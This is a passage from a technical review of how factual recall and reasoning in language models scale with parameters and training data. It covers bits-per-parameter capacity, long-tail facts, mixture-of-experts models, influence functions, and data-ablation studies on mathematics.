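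They then compared the best model size for each skill with the best size for general text, which they took from the Llama 3 curves. They call a skill capacity-hungry if its best split has more parameters than the one for general text, and data-hungry if it has more training tokens. Factual questions were capacity-hungry, especially at the lower budgets, and code was data-hungry. The researchers first saw this on nine datasets and then confirmed it on ten held-out datasets.

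The training mixture affected this result but does not fully explain it. About 58% of the text was rich in facts and only 20% was code, so a model might have needed more tokens to see enough code. Roberts and colleagues tested this by varying the share of factual text from 22% to 85% and the share of code from 11% to more than 80%, training 16 models on each mixture. The best model size for code rose with the share of code. But when they compared factual questions and code at equal shares of relevant text, the best model size was still larger for factual questions. It also rose faster for factual questions than for code as the share of relevant text grew.

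Chinchilla recalled more facts than Gopher with a quarter of the parameters, probably because Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. Gopher had about one training token per parameter and Chinchilla had 20. This is consistent with recall being capacity-hungry, which means only that recall depends more on parameters than general text prediction does. Recall can still improve with fewer parameters and more text if the larger model had too little text.

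The evidence for a difference between facts and code is fairly strong, but the study's title, which contrasts knowledge with reasoning, goes further than its data:

- **Code stands in for all reasoning.** Roberts and colleagues made this choice to avoid having to define reasoning, and they acknowledge that other kinds may behave differently. They also removed the MMLU subjects that do not depend on prior knowledge, so the study says little about mathematics or formal logic as exam subjects.
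- **The factual datasets include reading comprehension.** All nine come from just four collections, and one of these is SQuAD, where the answer is normally a phrase in a supplied passage. SQuAD showed the same capacity-hungry pattern as the others. If the models had the passages in front of them, additional parameters must help with something besides storing facts.
- **The mixture tests used only the smallest budget.** Repeating them at every budget would have meant training well over 1,000 more models.

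The size of the effect at larger budgets is also unclear. Roberts and colleagues measured the best model size on three validation sets (text kept out of training to measure the loss), one of code and two of web pages. The best sizes differed by over 30% at the smallest budget, but by only somewhat more than 10% at the three largest. Equal-compute curves also become flatter as budgets grow, so a slightly wrong split between parameters and training text raises the loss less. The largest budget in the study was less than a ten-thousandth of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations planned for Llama 3.

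Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, also found that code models need a lot of training data, but explained it differently. They trained 117 models on code alone, then tested three ways of splitting a larger compute budget between parameters and training text. The loss was 0.2568 with 20 tokens per parameter, 0.2538 with 150, and 0.2585 with 424. The best split therefore used far more text per parameter than is usually recommended for ordinary language.

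Luo and colleagues suggest that code requires so much training data because it is repetitive. Programs reuse the same few structures, so a model must see a lot of code to encounter anything new. If they are right, the need for data may come from how people write programs, and the result may not apply to other kinds of reasoning. They also found that additional parameters helped more with code than with ordinary language, so needing a lot of data does not mean that a skill gains little from a larger model.

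### Mathematics in place of code

Chinchilla's results give one reason to doubt that mathematics gains as much as code from more training text. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla needed 11% fewer bits to encode a collection of computer code, but only 3% fewer for a collection of mathematics problems. The number of bits is another measure of how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that some of this test text may have been in Chinchilla's larger training set, which could have inflated either figure.

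*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) looks at mathematics directly, using public scores for 285 open models. It estimates how strongly each of four skills rises with the logarithm of the number of parameters and of training tokens:

| Skill | Test | Effect of parameters | Effect of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH, level 5 | 0.432 | 0.774 |
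| Following instructions | IFEval | 0.190 | 0.324 |
| Common sense | HellaSwag | 0.840 | 0.384 |
| Logic and language puzzles | BBH | 0.656 | 0.445 |

Mathematics scores depended more on the amount of training text than on model size, which fits the theory that reasoning needs a lot of training data. Logic scores depended more on model size, but that difference is only about one standard error, so it could be chance. The difference for mathematics is more than three standard errors. The paper presents its results as agreeing with Roberts and colleagues, but this agreement depends on counting BBH as a question-answering test, although the paper also describes it as a test of logical deduction.

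The same paper calculates the best split between parameters and training tokens for each skill, but the results are unrealistic. At about 4 × 10²¹ operations, the calculated best mathematics model has only 70 million parameters and is trained on 9.5 trillion tokens. This follows from the form of the equation. With a fixed budget, doubling the tokens means halving the parameters, and the equation predicts nearly the same gain or loss from every such exchange. Unlike an equal-compute curve, it has no minimum between the extremes, so the best split falls at whichever limit the researchers set. The results suggest whether a skill benefits more from extra parameters or extra tokens, but not how far to shift the split.

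The open models also differ in many ways besides size and number of training tokens. Over the years, developers have both used more tokens and improved the text itself, for example by adding specialised mathematics text. Better text may explain some of the apparent effect of tokens on mathematics.

*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment with mathematics. A mixture of experts is a model that contains many sub-networks (the "experts") and uses only a few of them for each token, so adding experts increases the total number of parameters without increasing the compute per token. The researchers trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, all on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of which were mathematics.

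Scores on TriviaQA kept improving as the number of parameters grew. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, improved up to a point and then got worse, even though the larger models were still getting better at predicting their training text. GSM8K scores peaked at around 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 6 billion parameters in total. Reinforcement learning raised the scores, as did having each model answer every problem 128 times and taking the most common answer, but with either method the models with the most parameters still did worse. A second set of models, trained mostly on Python code, showed a similar pattern on programming tests.

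This is better evidence than code alone that recall and mathematics respond differently to size. It is only indirect evidence about the effect of more training text, because every model was trained on the same number of tokens. The experiment shows that too many parameters can hurt mathematics when text is limited. Nakamura and colleagues note that with more text the best number of parameters might be higher, even for reasoning.

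Scores measured right after pretraining may also understate what text contributes to mathematics. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares pretrained models' scores with the best scores that models of similar training compute reach after further training. Pretrained models were already close to those scores on MMLU-Pro but far below them on difficult competition mathematics. Additional text might therefore prepare a model for mathematics without raising its score until later training.

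### How large must a model be to combine facts?

A model can sometimes combine facts without writing out any steps, which researchers call implicit reasoning. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked how many parameters this takes. They trained small models on knowledge graphs, collections of facts that each link two things by a relation, such as "Washington, capital of, United States". They left out some facts that follow from the others. For example, if A is the father of B and B is the father of C, then A is the grandfather of C. They tested the models on 1,000 of the missing facts, with ten answer options for each.

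One experiment used FB15K-237, a real graph with 310,116 facts about 14,505 people, places and other things. Larger models always fitted the training facts better. But after long training, the loss on facts missing from the training data first fell and then rose as model size increased.

The harm came from overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples so closely that it gets worse at new ones. If the researchers compared the models at their best points in training, the larger ones could match the smaller ones. So for a given set of facts, there is a smallest sufficient model size. A larger model brings no benefit, but it does worse only if training goes on too long. The training also repeated the same facts unusually often. At 1,024 facts per step, 10,000 steps would go through FB15K-237 about 33 times, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues used less than one full pass through their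 text.

The sufficient size depended on how complicated the graph was. Wang, Tan and colleagues measured this with what they call graph search entropy:

H = (number of things in the graph) × (log λ + Hʳ)

The formula describes a random walk from one thing to the next along the relations. The term log λ is the uncertainty about which thing comes next, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of connections. Hʳ is the uncertainty about which kind of relation the walk follows. Across the artificial graphs, the sufficient size rose by about 124 parameters for each additional bit of entropy, or 0.008 bits per parameter. The relationship was fairly tight (R² = 0.85) and came close to predicting the best size for FB15K-237.

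More facts improved the models' reasoning and also raised the number of parameters needed, so this kind of reasoning depends on both data and size. The result is hard to apply to exams because the clearest trends came from graphs in which random numbers replaced all the names, so the models could not use the meanings of words. The models also could not write out any steps.

Larger models also seem to need a great deal of training text before they can combine facts in this way. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion parameters began to show the simplest reasoning across two facts without written steps only after a trillion training tokens. Gopher was trained on less than a third as much text, but the models are too different to apply the same threshold directly to it.

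## Why does remembering facts take so many parameters?

A model cannot work out the year a museum opened from other things it has learned, so a model that can give the opening years of a million museums must store them all in its parameters. By contrast, a model that has learned long multiplication does not need to store the products, because that one procedure works for any two numbers.

Information theory measures the space a fact takes up, in bits. Identifying one of n equally likely possibilities takes log₂ n bits, so one bit is enough to distinguish between two. If an institution's founding year is equally likely to be any year in a 500-year range, storing it takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits.

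Better training cannot remove the need for more parameters to store more facts. A model with W parameters of c bits each can take at most 2^(cW) different forms. A list of n unrelated yes-or-no facts has 2ⁿ possible versions, so a model that can store any version without errors needs at least n bits of parameters (cW ≥ n). *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument to show that the number of parameters an ordinary model needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of arbitrary facts it memorizes.

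### How many bits fit in a parameter?

Developers usually train models with 16-bit numbers, but only some of those bits store facts. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured how many in an earlier part (2024) of *Physics of Language Models*. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They turned these facts into short biographies and trained models from scratch on those alone.

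Because the facts were random, the researchers knew how much information each biography contained. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so each date carried 16.0 bits. The birth city was one of 200 (7.6 bits), the university one of 300 (8.2), the major one of 100 (6.6) and the employer one of 263 (8.0). With one more bit for the pronoun, the total was about 48 bits per person. The biographies also gave a working city, but this was always the city of the employer's headquarters. A model could store the 263 employers' headquarters cities once and derive everyone's working city from them, so this fact took almost no extra space.

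Allen-Zhu and Li used each model's accuracy to calculate the smallest number of bits it must have stored. Models that saw every fact 1,000 times during training stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that ratio, the facts about a million people, including their names, take about 55 million bits and would fit in about 28 million parameters. The ratio was nearly the same for models of different sizes, shapes and designs. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits preserved the ratio, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7.

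*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, for random strings instead of biographies. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The researchers calculated how many fewer bits it would take to encode the strings with the trained model's help, and counted that reduction as memorized information. As they added more strings, the total rose and then levelled off, at about 25 million bits for a model with 6.86 million parameters, equivalent to roughly 36,000 strings. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

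Both figures depend on the set-up. Morris and colleagues describe theirs as a lower bound, since training may not find the most efficient way to store the strings. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), another family of small models stored only about 0.78 bits per parameter when memorizing random labels.

### Why real models store far fewer facts

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters can store 140 billion bits, or about 16 billion founding years at 9 bits each. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 28 billion founding years. These are idealized upper limits, because they leave no space for the institutions' names, grammar or any skill. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that even a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined, though real models of that size recall far less.

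Remembering facts takes many parameters partly because training text repeats most facts too rarely. When models were trained on each biographical fact 100 times instead of 1,000, their capacity to store facts fell from 2 bits per parameter to 1. These counts include different wordings of the same fact. In one pass through a large collection of web pages, a model might encounter the capital of the United States a million times, but the opening year of a small museum only once or twice.

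Another reason is that most training text contains few useful facts. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much junk text. For facts that appeared 100 times, capacity fell by a factor of 20, to about a twentieth of a bit per parameter. At that rate, a 70-billion-parameter model would hold fewer than 400 million founding years. For facts that appeared 1,000 times, capacity fell by a factor of only 1.3. Adding a special token to the start of each useful passage, like putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, cut the twentyfold loss to twofold. The models learned to store more from the marked passages without any instruction about what the marker meant.

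Real text also contains far more information than a model can store. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 29 billion bits, or about one bit for every 500 tokens. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorized individual passages until they ran out of capacity. With more text than that, they memorized less about each passage and became better at predicting new text. The researchers suggest that a full model has to save space by storing what many passages have in common. If so, a fact that appears in only one passage is among the first to be lost. Models also sometimes fail to retrieve facts they have stored.

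### The long tail

A few facts appear constantly in training text, while a very large number, called the long tail, appear only rarely. To test how much this matters, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each quiz question and its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence.

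They tested several families of models, including BLOOM, an open family whose largest model has 176 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, that model correctly answered about 25% of questions that had about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. The count of relevant documents is approximate. In a sample of 300, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information.

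Questions about rare facts do not seem to be inherently harder, since people who could read the source text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on a full collection of web text and once without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Removing the documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that originally had many of them, but made little difference for rare facts, which the model mostly got wrong anyway. This is good evidence that repetition itself improves recall.

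The long tail can also explain why recall rises with the logarithm of model size. Suppose there are a billion facts and they follow Zipf's law, meaning that the number of times the k-th most common fact appears is proportional to 1/k. The most common million facts then account for 68% of all mentions, the most common ten million for 78%, and the most common hundred million for 89%. If facts come up in questions as often as they do in text, each tenfold increase in the number of facts stored adds about 11 percentage points to recall. Storage capacity is proportional to the number of parameters, so each tenfold increase in model size should add about the same amount.

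Kandpal and colleagues saw this pattern in BLOOM's answers to questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Its scores rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. If that line is extended far beyond the data, it reaches human accuracy at over 10¹⁸ parameters, though the paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵. Either number is hundreds of times larger than any model mentioned here. The comparison also favors the people, because they had the source text.

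Kandpal and colleagues estimate that collecting five times as much text would bring only small gains, since a fact with 10 relevant documents would still have only about 50. Facts that are rare in one collection also tend to be rare in others. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of this research by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), describes persistent failures on rare, specialized, cultural and time-dependent facts, even though average performance has improved.

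### Combining model size and topic frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured the effects of size and frequency together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated system checked each reference against databases, and a language model judged whether it was relevant. Each reference received a quality score between 0 and 1.

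The main analysis used 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, ranging in size from 1 to 405 billion parameters. Their average quality rose with the logarithm of size, and the fitted line accounted for about 79% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.794). Llama models scored above the line, while Gemma and Qwen models scored below it, so training and data evidently matter as well as size.

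Smith and colleagues then fitted a formula to all 384 combinations of model and topic:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of published works on the topic. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the result between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula predicts a quality of 0.58 for climate change and 0.15 for rural school dropout.

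The R² of this formula is 0.599, lower than the 0.794 for averages over 24 topics, because single topics vary more. For the same 384 combinations, size alone accounts for 42% of the variation, and topic frequency accounts for another 18%.

According to the formula, increasing parameters tenfold improves recall as much as increasing the number of published works on a topic about 1,600-fold. But this doesn't measure the value of repetition, because new papers also introduce new facts. The study is correlational, and the number of published works is only a rough guide to what was in the training text.

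The larger models correctly cited less famous work. The papers that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations with 8 billion parameters and 806 with 405 billion. The smallest models often produced references that followed a template. For example, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters named an author called Smith in all 24 topics.

Even the largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on school dropout would take about 50 trillion parameters. The published coefficients give about 33 trillion, which is still about 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

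### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

If recall depends so strongly on size, a test of obscure facts might reveal how large a model is, even when its developer keeps this secret. Bojie Li built such a test, with 1,400 questions, in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). Of these, 557 ask for facts from the database Wikidata, most often founding years. Another 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one associated paper, system, institution or co-author. A language model wrote 401 others, mostly easy ones, and Li added the remaining 97 from other sources. Li excluded questions that a model could answer by following a rule. The revised version counts only 1,311 questions towards the score because the rest turned out to be ambiguous or wrong.

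The questions fall into seven tiers of 200, based on the answers of six reference models of increasing size. A question is in the third tier, for example, if Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters answered it correctly but Qwen 2.5 with 7.6 billion did not. The seventh tier contains questions that none of the six answered correctly. A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores.

Li tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, with an R² of 0.910. The test's design partly explains why the trend is a straight line. Each of the five open reference models is 4 to 15 times the size of the one before, and every tier counts equally, so moving up one reference model adds roughly one tier to the score. Most of the other 88 models also fell close to the line, which the design did not guarantee.

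To see how well the test predicts size, Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The typical error was a factor of 1.48, but the 90% prediction band extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so a model estimated at one trillion parameters could plausibly have anywhere from about 310 billion to 3.2 trillion.

The estimates for closed models are even less reliable. Li's first version put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), two researchers writing as Sturb and LawrenceC found two major problems. Li's code subtracted points for wrong answers but raised any negative tier score to zero, which inflated the scores of small models. In addition, about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or came with wrong answers. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Li agreed that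 the test could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version no longer subtracts points for wrong answers and gives 4.7 trillion, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

Refusals can also make a model appear to store fewer facts than it does, because a refusal scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%. On fifth-tier questions, Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the time and the older model 15%. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds.

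The facts are also partly predictable. If a model can infer which century an institution dates from, it needs only log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, to store the exact year, instead of 9. Li tried to limit such guessing, for example by requiring a specific piece of evidence about each computer scientist for full credit. The predictability that remains reduces the number of bits needed to store a fact, but not to zero.

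### Rare facts and the "Densing Law"

Small models have improved very quickly on general benchmarks. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measure this using "capability density". They estimate how large a model from a standard reference series would have to be to match a given model's score, then divide that size by the model's actual size. A 3-billion-parameter model that performs as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

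Xiao and colleagues calculated density for 29 open pretrained models, using MMLU and tests of logic, mathematics and programming. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. An updated analysis of 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 gives 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the best new models a year later would need only about a tenth as many parameters to reach the same scores. The exact rate is uncertain, partly because Xiao and colleagues trained reference models with at most 0.8 billion parameters and had to extrapolate to estimate the density of larger models.

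If recall of rare facts had followed the same trend, scores on Li's test would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month among models of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the actual rise was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Sturb and LawrenceC had already checked this result in the first version, and it held when they allowed for differences between developers and model families and when they corrected the scoring.

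Li also compared other tests at fixed model size. Each month, scores rose by about 2 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, by 0.58 points on MMLU, and by only 0.03 points on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions. Just ten models had published SimpleQA scores, however. Many MMLU subjects rely heavily on recall, but exams mostly ask for facts that appear in many textbooks, and even a small model probably has room for those. Better training can therefore raise MMLU scores by helping the model learn these facts and use them to choose the right option.

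Li concludes that facts cannot be compressed the way skills can. The counting argument limits how many facts a model can store, but it doesn't explain why models far below that limit failed to improve. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with marked passages suggests that better-prepared text could help a model of the same size store more facts. Developers may have had little reason to train models on obscure facts. Newer models may also refuse to answer more often, which would hide some of their progress. Recall of rare facts barely improved at fixed model size during these years, but this doesn't prove that improvement was impossible.

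### Total and active parameters

A larger dense model can store more facts, but it also does more computation for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, computation per token depends only on the active parameters, the ones used for that token. If recall mainly requires storage, it should depend on total parameters rather than active ones.

In Li's data on 41 such models, total size predicted scores better than active size did, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that this exaggerates the difference, because active size varied little among the models, most of which had 10 to 40 billion active parameters. In the first version of the test, estimates based on total size were typically wrong by a factor of 1.49, and those based on active size by a factor of 1.69.

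Controlled experiments provide stronger evidence. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 32 experts that used only 8.8% of their parameters for each token. Dense models with the same total number of parameters stored only 1.3 times as much knowledge.

Jelassi and colleagues trained one set of dense models and mixtures of experts on general text and another set on mostly mathematical text, using 65 billion tokens for each set. With the same total number of parameters, the mixtures of experts roughly matched the dense models on questions about world knowledge. They did worse on common sense and mathematics, where increasing the number of active parameters helped more.

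A likely explanation is that a single expert can hold a fact such as someone's phone number, so the model only needs to send that person's name to the right expert. Reasoning may require the model to combine many pieces of information at once, which depends on the width of the layers that process each token. Jelassi and colleagues proved this for a one-layer model that must determine whether two points in a network are connected by a path of exactly two links. If the layer is too narrow, no number of experts is enough. The result fits the experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, in which adding experts kept improving quiz scores but eventually made arithmetic scores worse.

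### Storing facts outside the main network

If facts mainly need storage space, a model could keep many of them outside its main network. DeepSeek's Engram and Apple's hierarchical memories both add a large memory, and the model fetches only the entries relevant to the current text. The entries still take up space but add little computation per token.

A model can also look facts up in documents. Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the three Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched each question, using a standard search method based on shared words. Accuracy improved for common facts and especially for rare ones. When the researchers supplied the correct paragraph themselves, the models did best on the rarest facts, just as people had. The search method didn't always find the right paragraph, and it did slightly worse for rare facts. Chatbots that search the web use the same approach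 with a much larger collection of documents, so they can answer many questions about facts that their parameters don't contain.

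## Where in the training text do correct answers come from?

A model that answers from its parameters can't link to its source the way a chatbot that searches the web can, because every training document adjusts the same billions of numbers. Researchers can still estimate which documents affected an answer, count how often the training text contains matching phrases, or change the text and train a new model. These methods are rough, but their results generally suggest that facts and mathematics depend on different kinds of text.

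### How influence functions work

To measure exactly how a document affected an answer, researchers would have to remove it, train the model again and compare the results. That is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. An influence function uses a model that is already trained to estimate how the probability of an answer would change if one document had counted slightly more in training. The formula is

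influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

Here f is the logarithm of the answer's probability, and L is the model's loss on the document. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the rate at which a quantity changes as each parameter increases. H is the curvature of the loss over the whole training text, which is roughly how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values.

Suppose a model has only one parameter. Increasing it raises f at a rate of 3 and lowers the document's loss at a rate of 2, so ∇f = 3 and ∇L = −2. If H is 4, the influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. Giving the document an extra weight of 0.001 would raise the logarithm of the answer's probability by about 0.0015. If H were 8, the influence would be half as large. In a real model, H has a row and a column for each of billions of parameters, so researchers have to approximate it.

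### Facts and procedures in 5 million documents

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used influence functions to compare factual questions with mathematics. The two models, both from the company Cohere, had 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as what year a particular library opened, and 40 mathematics questions for which it wrote out the steps. The mathematics consisted of two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and simple linear equations.

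Ranking all the training text for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining. The researchers therefore sampled 5 million 512-token documents and looked for the answer to each question in the 500 documents that most influenced it. For the smaller model, they found answers to 55% of the factual questions but only two of the 40 mathematics questions (5%, though the paper reports 7.4%). For the larger model, they found answers to 30% of the factual questions and none of the mathematics questions.

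The influential documents for mathematics usually showed how to solve the same kind of problem with other numbers. For the slope questions, the 100 most influential documents often included a formula such as (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) or a short computer program that calculates the slope. Such documents appeared for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that strongly influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, while most factual questions depended on separate sets of documents. This overlap mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, so similar wording can't explain most of it.

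This is good evidence that the models had learned a procedure from many examples, but there are several reasons for caution:

- **The sample was small.** It contained only 2.5 billion tokens of the models' training text, so the most influential documents for some questions may have been missing. Ruis and colleagues think it unlikely that this explains the result, since the documents they did find were clearly relevant.
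- **Some answers may not have been there to find.** For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample did contain answers to individual steps, and these were not among the top 500. But for slopes and equations, a search of part of the sample turned up only three such steps.
- **The mathematics was easy.** The researchers chose tasks on which the models scored at least 80%. The results may not apply to harder problems or to other kinds of reasoning.
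- **The calculation left out much of the model.** It covered only some of the parameters in each layer, and it ignored the text used for training after pretraining.

### How reliable are the rankings?

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions on models small enough to retrain. They trained each model twice, the second time without the sentences that linked the two parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. If only the first model recalled the fact, it had presumably learned it from the removed sentences, so influence functions should rank those sentences among the most influential.

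At best, 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of the fact. For a model trained on Wikipedia, one of the better methods mostly picked sentences that mentioned only one part, such as Paris but not France. Influence functions can evidently miss the statement a model learned from, so the figures of 55% and 30% may understate how much factual answers depend on such statements.

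The retraining also showed that a correct factual answer doesn't always come from a direct statement. The Wikipedia model answered correctly on about 660 of the facts that its text supported well. The retrained model got 261 of these wrong but still got about 400 right. Some statements may have slipped through the filter, and each question came with a list of possible answers, so the model could have used indirect clues. For example, a person's name can suggest a country of birth.

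The general finding about procedures is more trustworthy than any claim about a particular web page, because rankings of individual documents are less reliable than patterns across types of document. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) used a related method on models of 86 and 152 million parameters that were learning arithmetic. Changing the random starting point or other training settings produced a ranking of documents that had almost no correlation with the old one (at most 0.09), but the same types of document kept standing out.

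### Counting matches between questions and text

Kandpal and colleagues had linked accuracy on quiz questions to the number of training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, applied similar counts to several kinds of test, using the Pythia models and their public training text, the Pile. They paired phrases from each question with related phrases from its answer and counted the documents that contained both. They divided this number by the count for the question phrase to get a rough estimate of how strongly the text links the two. They then measured how strongly these estimates correlated with the probabilities the models gave to the answer phrases.

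The correlation was above 0.35 for the quiz questions in TriviaQA, and it rose with model size. For MMLU, the researchers split the 57 subjects into knowledge-intensive and reasoning-intensive groups. With three-word phrases, the correlation was higher for the knowledge group, at over 0.25, but with five-word phrases the two groups had similar correlations. For the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, they found no significant correlation.

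The GSM8K result is weak evidence, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of those problems. The researchers also define generalization as the opposite of memorization, so a low correlation counts as generalization even if the phrase counts were a poor measure of what the model had learned.

In an earlier experiment, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) found a strong link between how often a number appears in the training text and how accurately a model does arithmetic with it. They asked GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50. Given two solved examples, the model was 78 percentage points more accurate when the first number was among the 10% most frequent in the Pile than when it was among the 10% least frequent. For addition, the gap was 17 points.

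GPT-J's multiplication accuracy differed by more than 20 points between 23 and 24, whereas a model that had fully learned multiplication would do about equally well with both. GPT-J had seen even the rarer numbers millions of times, so it can't have been unfamiliar with them. Smaller and rounder numbers are probably more common and easier to multiply, which may explain part of the gap. But the gap also suggests that GPT-J remembered some products and had only partially learned the procedure. The gap was smaller in addition, where its overall accuracy was 88%, compared with 36% in multiplication. Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero, and there GPT-J was nearly perfect after eight examples and the gap almost disappeared.

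A more recent study, *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026), uses OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published all the training text. It compares how the models perform on questions based on that text and on questions they could not have seen. The 32-billion-parameter model answered 80–83% of multiple-choice questions about facts in its training text, but only 44% of questions about events after its release. On GSM8K, the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 90.1% of problems from its training text and 87.6% of new ones.

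The small gap in mathematics supports the view that the model had learned methods it could apply to new numbers. The large gap for facts is less surprising, since a model can't recall events that happened after its training. Ye and colleagues also removed any new factual question that one of their models could answer without options, which made the remaining questions harder, but there was still a gap without this filter. The study broadly agrees with Ruis and colleagues, but it compares what the model had and hadn't seen and does not trace the influence of individual documents.

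When training data is open, researchers can also search all of it. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that finds exact matches between a model's answer and OLMo 2's training text. It searches all 4.6 trillion tokens, which avoids the problem of a small sample. But an exact match doesn't prove that the model learned the answer from that document, and a document that teaches the same method with different numbers may not match.

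### Adding and removing mathematical text

In 2022, Google trained its general model PaLM further on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and mathematical web pages. The largest version of the resulting model, Minerva, scored 33.6% on the MATH competition problems, compared with 8.8% for PaLM. In 2024, DeepSeek reached 36.2% with DeepSeekMath, which had only 7 billion parameters but was trained on a 120-billion-token collection of mathematical web pages. DeepSeekMath averaged 54.9% on MMLU, up from 49.1% for the coding model it was built on. These models received extra training as well as different text, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of the mathematical text.

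In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment. They trained models from scratch on a mixture of web pages, books, code, mathematics and other text. They then repeated this without the mathematics or without the code, adding more of everything else to keep the number of tokens the same. The table gives the results for a dense model with 5 billion parameters.

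| Test | All text | Without mathematics | Without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic in words) | 64.6% | 44.3% | 63.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 38.0% | 11.6% | 45.4% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 15.6% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 48.8% | 49.4% | 25.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 58.3% | 60.0% | 61.0% |
| MMLU, STEM subjects | 45.9% | 45.3% | 48.6% |
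| MMLU, all subjects | 52.0% | 52.3% | 53.8% |

Without mathematical text in its training data, the model lost more than two thirds of its MATH-500 score. A billion-parameter model's score fell even further, from 22.8% to 3.0%. General web pages and books evidently could not replace text that showed how to do mathematics.

The mathematical text did little or no measurable harm to scores in other subjects. The MMLU average was 0.3 points higher without it, which is less than the standard error. ARC-Challenge rose by 1.7 points, also a small difference. However, Zhao and colleagues didn't test pure recall with a benchmark such as TriviaQA, so their results can't rule out a loss of rare facts.

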